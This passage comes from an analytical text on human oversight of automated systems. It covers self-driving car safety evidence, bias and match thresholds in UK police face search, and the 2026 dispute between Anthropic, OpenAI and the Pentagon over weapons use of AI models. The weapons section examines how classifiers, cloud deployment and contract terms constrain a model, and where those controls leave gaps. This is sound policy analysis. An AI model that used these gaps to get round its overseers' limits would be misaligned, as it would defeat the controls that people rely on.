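The *operational design domain*, a car's equivalent of a permitted scope, is the set of roads, speeds, places and weather in which a company has designed a vehicle to drive itself. In Tempe, Uber limited its cars to mapped routes and a top speed of 45 mph, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed them to drive in the dark.

Such a limit is stronger when software enforces it than when the operator has to. Uber's software would not start away from a mapped route, so an operator could not break that rule by accident, but she had to enforce the weather limits herself, which made them much weaker. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on a wide range of roads, and NHTSA called the company an industry outlier for combining this freedom with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. In July 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across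 a rural highway in Virginia, killing someone. Autopilot would not have been driving there if the software had refused to run on roads with crossing traffic.

A driverless car also needs a way to stop safely when it reaches the edge of its domain or a part fails. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. The side of a quiet street is usually a good place to stop, but the fast lane of a motorway is not. Uber's cars had a simple fallback that depended partly on the operator. As a car approached the end of its mapped area, it sounded an alert. If the operator did not take over, it sounded another and gradually slowed down.

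Like the trip on a furnace, this fallback works only if something triggers it in time. In Tempe, the car was on its mapped route in dry weather and had recorded no sensor or system failure. The woman was inside the domain Uber had chosen, but its software could not handle a pedestrian crossing mid-block. A narrower domain would have prevented the crash only if it had excluded roads where people might cross that way, which would have left very few city streets.

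Uber's test cars had already travelled this route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every trip was a full 11.2-mile loop. Even if nobody had died on any of those trips, the rule of three would show only that the death rate was likely below about one per 187,000 miles. American drivers average about one death per 75 million miles, based on the 2022 figure in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Uber's experience of the route therefore provided almost no evidence about fatal crashes, although the people who worked there probably thought it was extensive.

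### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat to correct the software's mistakes. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles with crashes by human drivers. They divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Single-vehicle crashes that caused an injury also fell significantly.

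Kusano and colleagues' earlier comparison covered 7.1 million miles. Overall, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than the human benchmark. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the researchers adjusted the benchmark for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The adjustment for unreported crashes matters because Waymo has to report minor bumps that an ordinary driver might not.

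As another check, researchers compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of the general driving population. Over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Because Waymo's cars are newer than most, the researchers also compared them with recent models that have modern driver assistance, and found reductions of 86% and 90%.

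These large effects appear in two kinds of data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a third method, which compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes. Its results agree for intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but the method cannot measure how often crashes happen. The rate comparisons are also less independent than they look, because Waymo researchers led the crash studies and two of them helped write the first insurance study.

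The comparisons measure the safety of a whole service, so they cannot separate the skill of the software from the effect of choosing suitable streets and weather. A benchmark that includes driving in conditions the taxis avoid would also make the taxis look safer. The difference may not matter to a passenger in Phoenix, but it matters to a regulator deciding whether to allow the same cars in a snowy city, because some of the measured safety may depend on the conditions where the taxis already drive.

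A study covering 56.7 million miles can detect a large fall in injuries but provides almost no evidence about deaths. At the American average of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over that distance.

### How many miles are enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. They took the rate for human drivers to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

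The number of test miles required depends on the death rate for human drivers. At the more recent rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, it falls to about 224 million miles, because a higher human death rate is easier to improve on. A single death during the test would raise Kalra and Paddock's original figure to roughly 430 million miles.

Such distances looked out of reach in 2016, but Waymo passed 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. At that pace, it would have reached 275 million around the middle of 2026. Reaching that distance would not by itself satisfy Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires no deaths and an essentially unchanged system. Waymo has changed its software and added cities while accumulating these miles,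 so an approver would have to decide how much the older miles still count.

Restricting a car's domain reduces the evidence needed mainly by removing conditions. Suppose an approver wants separate proof for dry days, dry nights, rain and snow, each at the standard of 275 million miles. A car approved for all four would need 1.1 billion miles, while one limited to dry days would need 275 million, plus another 275 million for each condition the company later wants to add.

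Restricting a driverless car to easier conditions does not reduce the miles needed to show that it is safe in them, and can even increase the number. The car is safer on easier roads, but so are the human drivers it is compared with. City streets with low speed limits, for example, may be safer than the average American road. If people on those streets caused 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless car would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than they are.

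The limit helps more by keeping possible harm small while evidence accumulates. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a year with the average death rate of human drivers would cause about one death every 15 years. An approver could accept that risk, study injuries and minor crashes, which happen far more often, and allow more cars or streets if the results are good. This is reasonable if fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths. But software that avoids many small collisions could still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed, such as misjudging pedestrians at night.

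Regulators may soon have to apply this reasoning to Tesla. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers commercially in Austin in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and it plans to expand to more places. It can no longer rely on a driver to catch the software's mistakes, so it needs evidence that the software can operate safely without one. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announces a much narrower inquiry, an audit of how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. When NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, the United States had no federal safety standard for automated driving systems.

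### The case for keeping a driver

Supporters of supervised driving can reply that Uber and Tesla did it badly. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman in Tempe, and Uber later found practical ways to keep operators attentive. It put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Other manufacturers also made it easier than Tesla did for drivers to stay involved. In the cars NHTSA compared with Tesla's, a driver could adjust the steering without switching off the assistance, whereas Tesla's Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then turned itself off.

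This reply is convincing about design but lacks measurements. NHTSA showed that Tesla was an outlier, but it did not show that drivers of rival cars catch most errors. The NTSB said only that Uber's changes "begin" to address the problem. Green would require agencies to prove that their oversight works before relying on it, and car manufacturers should have to do the same.

It may be better to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the software monitors. Volvo's emergency braking works this way. Boredom doesn't affect the software's monitoring, and the driver has to pay attention because nobody else is steering. The software can also make mistakes without much harm, as long as it doesn't brake needlessly too often. However, drivers who are paying to avoid the work of driving get very little relief from it.

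The strongest argument for supervised systems is the number of miles they can cover. Waymo's 200 million miles, accumulated over several years, are less than a hundredth of 1% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in one year. At the average human death rate, that distance would have led to about three deaths, which is the most that even perfect driverless taxis could have prevented. Two million supervised cars driving 10,000 miles each would cover 20 billion miles a year, with about 270 deaths at the human rate. A system that reduced deaths by only 10% would save about 27 lives a year, on roads that driverless taxis may not reach for a long time. But a system that made drivers 10% more dangerous would kill about 27 more people a year, and the gaps NHTSA found in Tesla's crash data were too large to tell whether Autopilot was reducing deaths or adding to them.

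## Police face search: a match threshold traded against human checking

A detective may have days to check a face match, so face search should be one of the easier uses of AI to control through human checking. British police relied heavily on human checking after tests showed that their software wrongly picked out Black and Asian people much more often than white people.

### How a face search works

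An officer begins with a *probe image*, a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The software compares the face with every photo in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the people with the highest scores as candidates, leaving out anyone who scores below a cut-off called the *match threshold*. Live face recognition, which European law partly bans, instead scans people as they walk past a camera.

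Suppose several searches produce ten candidates, five of them the right person. The right ones score 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.74, and the wrong ones score 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72 and 0.71. Candidates who score below the cut-off are removed from the list.

| Cut-off | Right people listed | Wrong people listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 removes all five wrong people but also three of the right ones. No cut-off separates the two groups completely, because one wrong person scores higher than three of the right ones.

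An administrator can change the cut-off without changing the software's ability to tell faces apart. A suitability threshold would specify the results the whole tool must achieve, whatever cut-off the police choose. For example, a force might require the software to find at least 95% of the people who are in the database, and to produce a wrong candidate in no more than 1% of searches for people who are not. It might also require both results for men and women of every ethnic group. Raising the cut-off reduces the number of wrong candidates but makes the software miss more people who are in the database, and lowering it does the opposite.

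### Unequal error rates

British police use software made by Cognitec to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photos taken of people in custody. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (December 2025) of an independent test.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which scientists used pictures of 401 people, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras, to search for them among about 180,000 custody photos. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches, so the software should have found them, and absent in another 3,914, so any candidate it returned was wrong.

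| Group | Wrong candidate at cut-off 0.80 | Wrong candidate at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
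| Everyone tested | 2.7% | 0.2% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At 0.90 the software produced no wrong candidates for any group, but it failed to find 17% of the Black men who were in the database. At 0.70 it found nearly everyone, but it produced a wrong candidate in 72% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 8% for white men. None of the five cut-offs in the laboratory's results meets the standard of 95% and 1% for every group. The closest is 0.85, where only the rate for Black women exceeds the 1% limit, and the laboratory did not consider the differences between groups at that setting statistically significant.

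At a match threshold of 0.80, the software's false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Critics often point out that false matches are therefore about 100 times as likely for some groups as for others. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the figure of 100 is imprecise because the rate for white people is so small that its standard error is as large as the rate.

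A false match puts people in the database at risk, rather than the person in the probe image. They may become suspects because they look like that person, and they are mostly of the same sex and ethnic group. The laboratory estimated that if probe images had the same demographic mix as arrests, Asian and Black people would make up 56% of the wrong top candidates at a cut-off of 0.70, compared with 17.5% of arrests.

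The figures in police use could be quite different. The test database had equal numbers of white, Asian and Black people, and the probe images were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many pictures from security cameras. The police database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. Wrong candidates are therefore probably more common in police work than in the test at the same cut-off.

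### The decision to lower the cut-off again

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing nationally. The chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The Council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, inspectors later gave slightly different timing, saying the Council told chief constables about the higher setting in November 2024 and lowered it the same month.

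The higher cut-off reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number producing a possible match would fall from about 14,000 to 3,500. The Council's documents describe this drop as a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

That conclusion depends on how many of the 10,500 missing results contained the right person. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest cut-off lost only about 8% of the true matches. Blurred images score lower, so the police may have lost far more, but the missing results may also have shown mainly strangers. To find out, someone would have had to follow up a sample of the results and count how many led to the right person. The share of searches that return somebody doesn't measure this, because it would be 100% even for software that returned a random face every time.

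The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off the police now use. The Home Office did say that at the cut-off in use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this rate is 99% at a cut-off of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. This suggests that the police use a cut-off around 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

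Nobody had told Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, about the bias either, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Its deputy head called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### A source of leads or a failed standard

The Home Office defends the lower cut-off by arguing that the software only suggests people for officers to investigate. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and has to look for other evidence before acting on it. If these checks work, a wrong candidate wastes some police time, while a missed match may leave a rapist free or a dead person unidentified. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from a search of the national database, according to the documents seen by Wilding and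 Boffey.

Critics see the same checks as an excuse for using a tool that had failed a fairness test. Liberty (2025), a civil rights group, objected that police had kept rolling out a system they knew was biased. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported.

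The Home Office's argument would be reasonable if officers rejected nearly every wrong candidate. But the laboratory had deliberately left human checking out of its test, and the Home Office cited training and procedures, not a measurement of how often officers fail to reject wrong candidates. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence, because such reports would not cover innocent people whom police questioned and released, or errors that nobody recognised.

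Human checking would also have to be very accurate to remove the inequality. At the test rates for a cut-off of 0.80, 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would produce a wrong candidate about 990 times. The same number of searches for white women who are not in the database would do so about 10 times. If officers rejected 90% of these candidates, about 99 searches for Black women and one for a white woman would still produce a false suspect. Checking would prevent most of the harm but leave the ratio between the groups at 99 to 1. Officers would have to reject 99% of the wrong candidates for Black women just to reach the number that white women face before any checking.

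### How accurately people check the results

People find it difficult to compare photographs of strangers, and face search makes this especially hard because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different. The remaining wrong candidates are lookalikes, so the same resemblance can lead both the software and the officer to a wrong match, which is a form of common-cause failure.

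In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to decide whether someone appeared in a list of candidates chosen by software that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better. A group of specialist examiners, with much more training and experience, was 20 percentage points more accurate.

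These errors include failures to recognise the right person, so they do not show how often the officers accepted a wrong candidate. British operators may also be better at checking matches than the Australian officers. Even so, the study shows that experience with a system is not enough to make someone good at checking its results.

Short training courses may not help much either. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Alice Towler and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy from courses lasting an hour or half a day, and only modest gains on some tests from a longer one. The Home Office responded to the bias partly by having police reissue their existing training and guidance. The reminder may make officers more careful, but it probably won't make them much better at recognising faces.

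A second review adds less protection than it seems to, because the investigating officer looks at the same blurred image and knows that the operator has already confirmed the match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different", and said that the label came from either a computer or a person. The volunteers' own judgements shifted towards the label in both cases. A police force could avoid some of this effect by hiding the operator's decision until the investigating officer has made one.

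Evidence unrelated to the face, such as fingerprints or phone location records, is a much better check. British officers are supposed to look for such evidence before acting on a match, but the policing inspectorate found in 2026 that investigators did not always do so. A match does not count as legal evidence of identity, but about a third of officers were unsure or wrong about this, according to Biometric Update. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

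National policy requires police forces to audit 1% of their search records to check that officers are following the rules. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes figures showing that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited at least that many. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and the other 22 sent in incomplete figures or none at all. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but they found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology and acted inappropriately. They also found photos in the database that police should have deleted, so some people were at risk of a false match only because of an administrative failure.

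### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A face search had matched a picture from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo. The report of the match carried a prominent warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reconstructed the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020).

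Detectives then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the same video. Her choice added little independent evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing the line-up with that video was likely to choose him too.

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in 2024. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up based on a face match. These rules are stronger than an instruction to corroborate, because they exclude the kind of evidence most likely to reproduce a mistaken match. Police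 also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

In a similar British case, police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to video of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He told the New Statesman that he had never been to the city (*Who polices policing AI?*, 2026). Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, reports that police held him for nine hours. Under the national guidance, officers were already supposed to corroborate matches, so repeating that instruction would be a weaker remedy than banning particular grounds for arrest, as Detroit did.

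### Replacing the software

Police could have bought better software instead of choosing between a biased setting and fewer leads. They were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's product, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office has chosen replacement software from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's test, the software found 100% of the people in the database and produced no wrong candidates, for every group and across a range of cut-offs. On these results, it would easily pass the standard of 95% and 1%, and police would not have to choose between finding suspects and treating groups equally.

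A perfect score in a test of this kind does not rule out errors. The Cognitec test included only 60 Black women. If none of them produced a false match, the rate among such women could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. Police therefore need to test the new software on real probe images and record how many leads are wrong.

In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. Eleven months later, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it announced that forces could start using the new software "from next year". It also plans to require independent bias testing and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force breaks the rules. It has not announced how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable. Without such a limit, a force could test its software,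 find a large disparity and again argue that officers will catch the mistakes.

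## Autonomous weapons: the dispute between Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

British police set their own cut-off for face search and refused to disclose it. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly in February 2026 over who should set such a standard, including whether a supplier may prohibit the use of its model in weapons.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic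 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

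### Anthropic's two claims about weapons

The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

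The first claim is that the models fall below a suitability threshold, and the second is that the necessary operational controls are missing. Either could be true without the other. There might still be no way to stop a much more accurate model after it makes a mistake, and engineers could build an excellent shutoff for a weapon that runs on a poor model.

Good guardrails would partly weaken the first claim. If a separate device, like the trip on a furnace, blocked most wrongful attacks, the model would not need to be as reliable. The device might prevent a weapon from firing outside a fixed area. But failing to fire can also kill people in combat, and the device could not shoot down an incoming missile that the model had failed to recognise.

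In his statement, Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His limit was therefore meant to be temporary, but he gave no figure for the reliability he would accept and did not list the guardrails he had in mind. Without a figure, nobody could tell when the limit should end, and Anthropic would in practice have been the judge. Utah's officials created the same problem when they asked for "consistent safety" without defining it.

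Amodei objected to domestic surveillance for a different reason, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He argued that the government may buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would make this worse, so no test result could resolve the objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) cited reliability as the reason for its objection to weapons and fundamental rights as the reason for its objection to surveillance.

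The separation is slightly less clear in Amodei's emails with the Pentagon, where Anthropic also raised the technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But fixing that fault would not have removed the main objection.

### What the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon held that the law, military commanders and its own testing should determine how it uses a model. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. When the talks with Anthropic failed, he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

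In public, the Pentagon and Anthropic largely agreed about how the military should use Claude for the time being. Pentagon officials did not say they wanted to do what Anthropic had prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in developing "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". The two sides disagreed about whether to put these limits in a contract. The Pentagon can change its own policy whenever it likes, but it would need a supplier's consent to change a contract.

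Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same point about authority in April, writing that "operational control" belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). By "operational control" he meant command over military operations, not safeguards around a model.

A practical argument also supports the Pentagon's side. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. This would work poorly for missile defence, where a call of a few minutes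 could take too long.

Both sides were therefore worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would fail to attack the right one. A useful standard would have to limit both errors, just as a standard for face search has to cover both wrong candidates and missed matches.

The Pentagon had some basis for judging models itself. Before it approved a new version of Claude for operational use, the department and its cloud providers gave the model prompts that mimicked real work and compared its answers with people's answers and with set baselines. Anthropic did not supervise these tests. The San Francisco court's account of them does not mention a score that a model had to reach.

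Neither side was in an ideal position to decide alone. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and could study its failures, but knew little about particular targets or missions. The Pentagon knew about these, but it was also the customer that wanted the weapons, and it would have been evaluating its own work.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline and announced it on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three things the company will not allow, including "use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract nevertheless permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

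OpenAI relied on several controls to keep its limits in force:

- The Pentagon may use the models only through the cloud, meaning that they run in data centres and not on *edge devices*, such as a computer on board a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden ones, and may update it.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearance help the government use the models, and its safety researchers stay involved.
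- The contract restricts some uses, and OpenAI could end it if the Pentagon broke the terms.

On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. The new wording bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data it has bought, and its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the system. This addressed Amodei's example of purchased records, although the word "intentionally" could still allow accidental collection. OpenAI announced no change to the terms on weapons.

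OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim seems fair at least on monitoring, because OpenAI has a chance of noticing a violation, whereas Anthropic would have had to learn of one from someone else. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software scored the prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

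That chance depends on the classifiers' miss rate, for which OpenAI gave no figure. It said only that it was "confident" the Pentagon could not use its models to power autonomous weapons.

### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

OpenAI's main technical argument was that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on an edge device. This is true of only some weapons, because choosing a target and steering towards it are separate tasks.

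| Task | Could a model in a distant data centre do it? |
|---|---|
| Choose a building to attack from satellite images | Yes, because a delay of several seconds hardly matters |
| Assign targets to a group of drones | Yes, as long as the drones stay connected |
| Steer a drone during the last second before impact | Probably not, because the delay would be too long |
| Continue an attack after the enemy has jammed the connection | No |

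Suppose a model in a data centre analyses video from a drone, picks out a parked lorry and sends its coordinates to a launcher. Conventional software then fires a missile at those coordinates. If nobody approves the attack, this is a fully autonomous weapon by Amodei's definition, even though the model is hundreds of miles from the missile. A two-second delay would not make the missile miss a parked lorry. A lorry moving at 60 mph would travel about 54 metres in that time, so the missile would need its own way to follow it.

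Keeping the model in the cloud therefore prevents it from being the part of a weapon that works without a connection, but the model could still choose whom to attack while connected. OpenAI depends on its other controls to prevent that.

The classifiers may struggle because the text of a request doesn't show how the answer will be used, just as a model cannot recognise a phishing email by its text. A request to rank the vehicles in a video by how likely they are to carry soldiers looks the same whether an analyst will read the answer or a launcher will act on it. OpenAI's staff could tell the difference if the Pentagon showed them how it has connected the model to its other systems, and in that case they are probably the more useful safeguard.

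Cloud deployment lets OpenAI withdraw access to stop a use it has discovered. But the Pentagon did not want Anthropic to have this same power, and an enemy could also cut off access by jamming the connection.

### What the contract leaves to Pentagon policy

The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is narrower than the company's own rule against directing autonomous weapons at all. If none of these requires human control, the clause does not prohibit the use.

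The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it also allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, although most of these need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition.

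A commander might exercise judgment by choosing an area, a time and a type of target, then leave the weapon to find targets within those limits. Pentagon lawyers could reasonably conclude that the directive does not require human control over each attack, in which case OpenAI's clause would not stop the model from directing the weapon. The word "independently" leaves a second gap. An operator who approves 50 targets in ten minutes has 12 seconds for each, and it is hard to say whether the operator or the model is directing the weapon. People who supervise software that rarely fails also tend to stop checking it, as the Autopilot crashes showed.

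OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes cannot loosen it. In the wording OpenAI published, the directive's date appears in the sentence about testing but not in the clause about human control. Even if the whole contract is tied to the 2023 directive, that directive already permits autonomous weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

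The directive is more demanding about testing. Developers must verify that the system meets its specification, validate that it does what its users need, and test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the chance and consequences of unintended attacks.

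The directive specifies what kind of evidence a developer must produce and requires some controls, but it sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks and no minimum number of trials. Senior officials decide for each weapon what level of performance is good enough.

Suppose those officials decided to accept no more than one wrongful attack in 1,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a wrongful attack. Simulation might provide many of them, but only if the simulated enemy behaved like a real one. Unlike software that reads X-rays, a weapon faces an enemy who may try to deceive it. If the enemy finds out that the weapon mistakes farm vehicles for rocket launchers, they can exploit this in every later battle, and the trials would no longer represent real use.

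New versions would require more trials. According to the San Francisco court, Anthropic cannot update Claude the way other companies update ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Trials of the old model would then be weak evidence about the new one, just as miles driven with Waymo's older software are weak evidence about its current software.

The Pentagon does not seem to have rewritten the directive in the first half of 2026. Hegseth's January memorandum changed what suppliers had to accept in their contracts, and in July the Arms Control Association still described the directive's reviews as the existing process. In October, Hegseth told officials to find regulations that slow the adoption of technology and could be changed without a vote in Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. The department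 could change the directive this way because it wrote it, but the published account of his order does not name the directive.

Hegseth also asked for about $50 billion to move the military from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. Many of these would carry supplies or look for mines and never choose a target. For systems that do choose targets, the number in use would matter as much as the error rate. If one attack in 1,000 is wrongful, 2,000 attacks would produce about two wrongful ones, and a million would produce about 1,000. An official who approves one weapon at a time may never see this total.

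### The case for a fixed threshold

Some critics think neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers should set the standard. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2025 that governments should prohibit generative AI from controlling any weapon. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes Claude and OpenAI's models. She argued that these models produce false statements that look correct too often to be used where a mistake can kill someone. Her suitability threshold excludes the whole category of technology and goes further than Anthropic's rule, which applied only to weapons with no human involved.

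In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued more broadly that general-purpose AI models should meet the established limits on risk that defence and other safety-critical systems already have to meet. Those limits go back to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. In their view, AI companies had replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones and used talk of an arms race to justify more risk. They wanted democratic institutions to decide how much danger to human life is acceptable.

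On this argument, both companies made a decision that was not theirs. Anthropic judged its model too unreliable and OpenAI judged its controls good enough, but neither gave a figure. A Pentagon official who approved a weapon without a numerical limit would be open to the same criticism.

The opposing view is that the Pentagon should accredit models for one use at a time. Konrad and colleagues argue for this approach in general, and Stix and colleagues show why it makes sense for an army by comparing transcribing archives with choosing targets. Anthropic was already doing something similar when it allowed Claude to analyse intelligence but not to run an autonomous weapon.

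A drone's share of wrong attacks also depends on where it is used, even if its accuracy stays the same. A drone that correctly tells military vehicles from civilian ones 99% of the time would attack 495 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones on a battlefield with 500 of each, so 1% of its attacks would be wrong. In a town with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it would attack about 10 of each, so half of its attacks would be wrong. An approver who accepted no more than 1% wrong attacks could allow the drone on the battlefield but not in the town.

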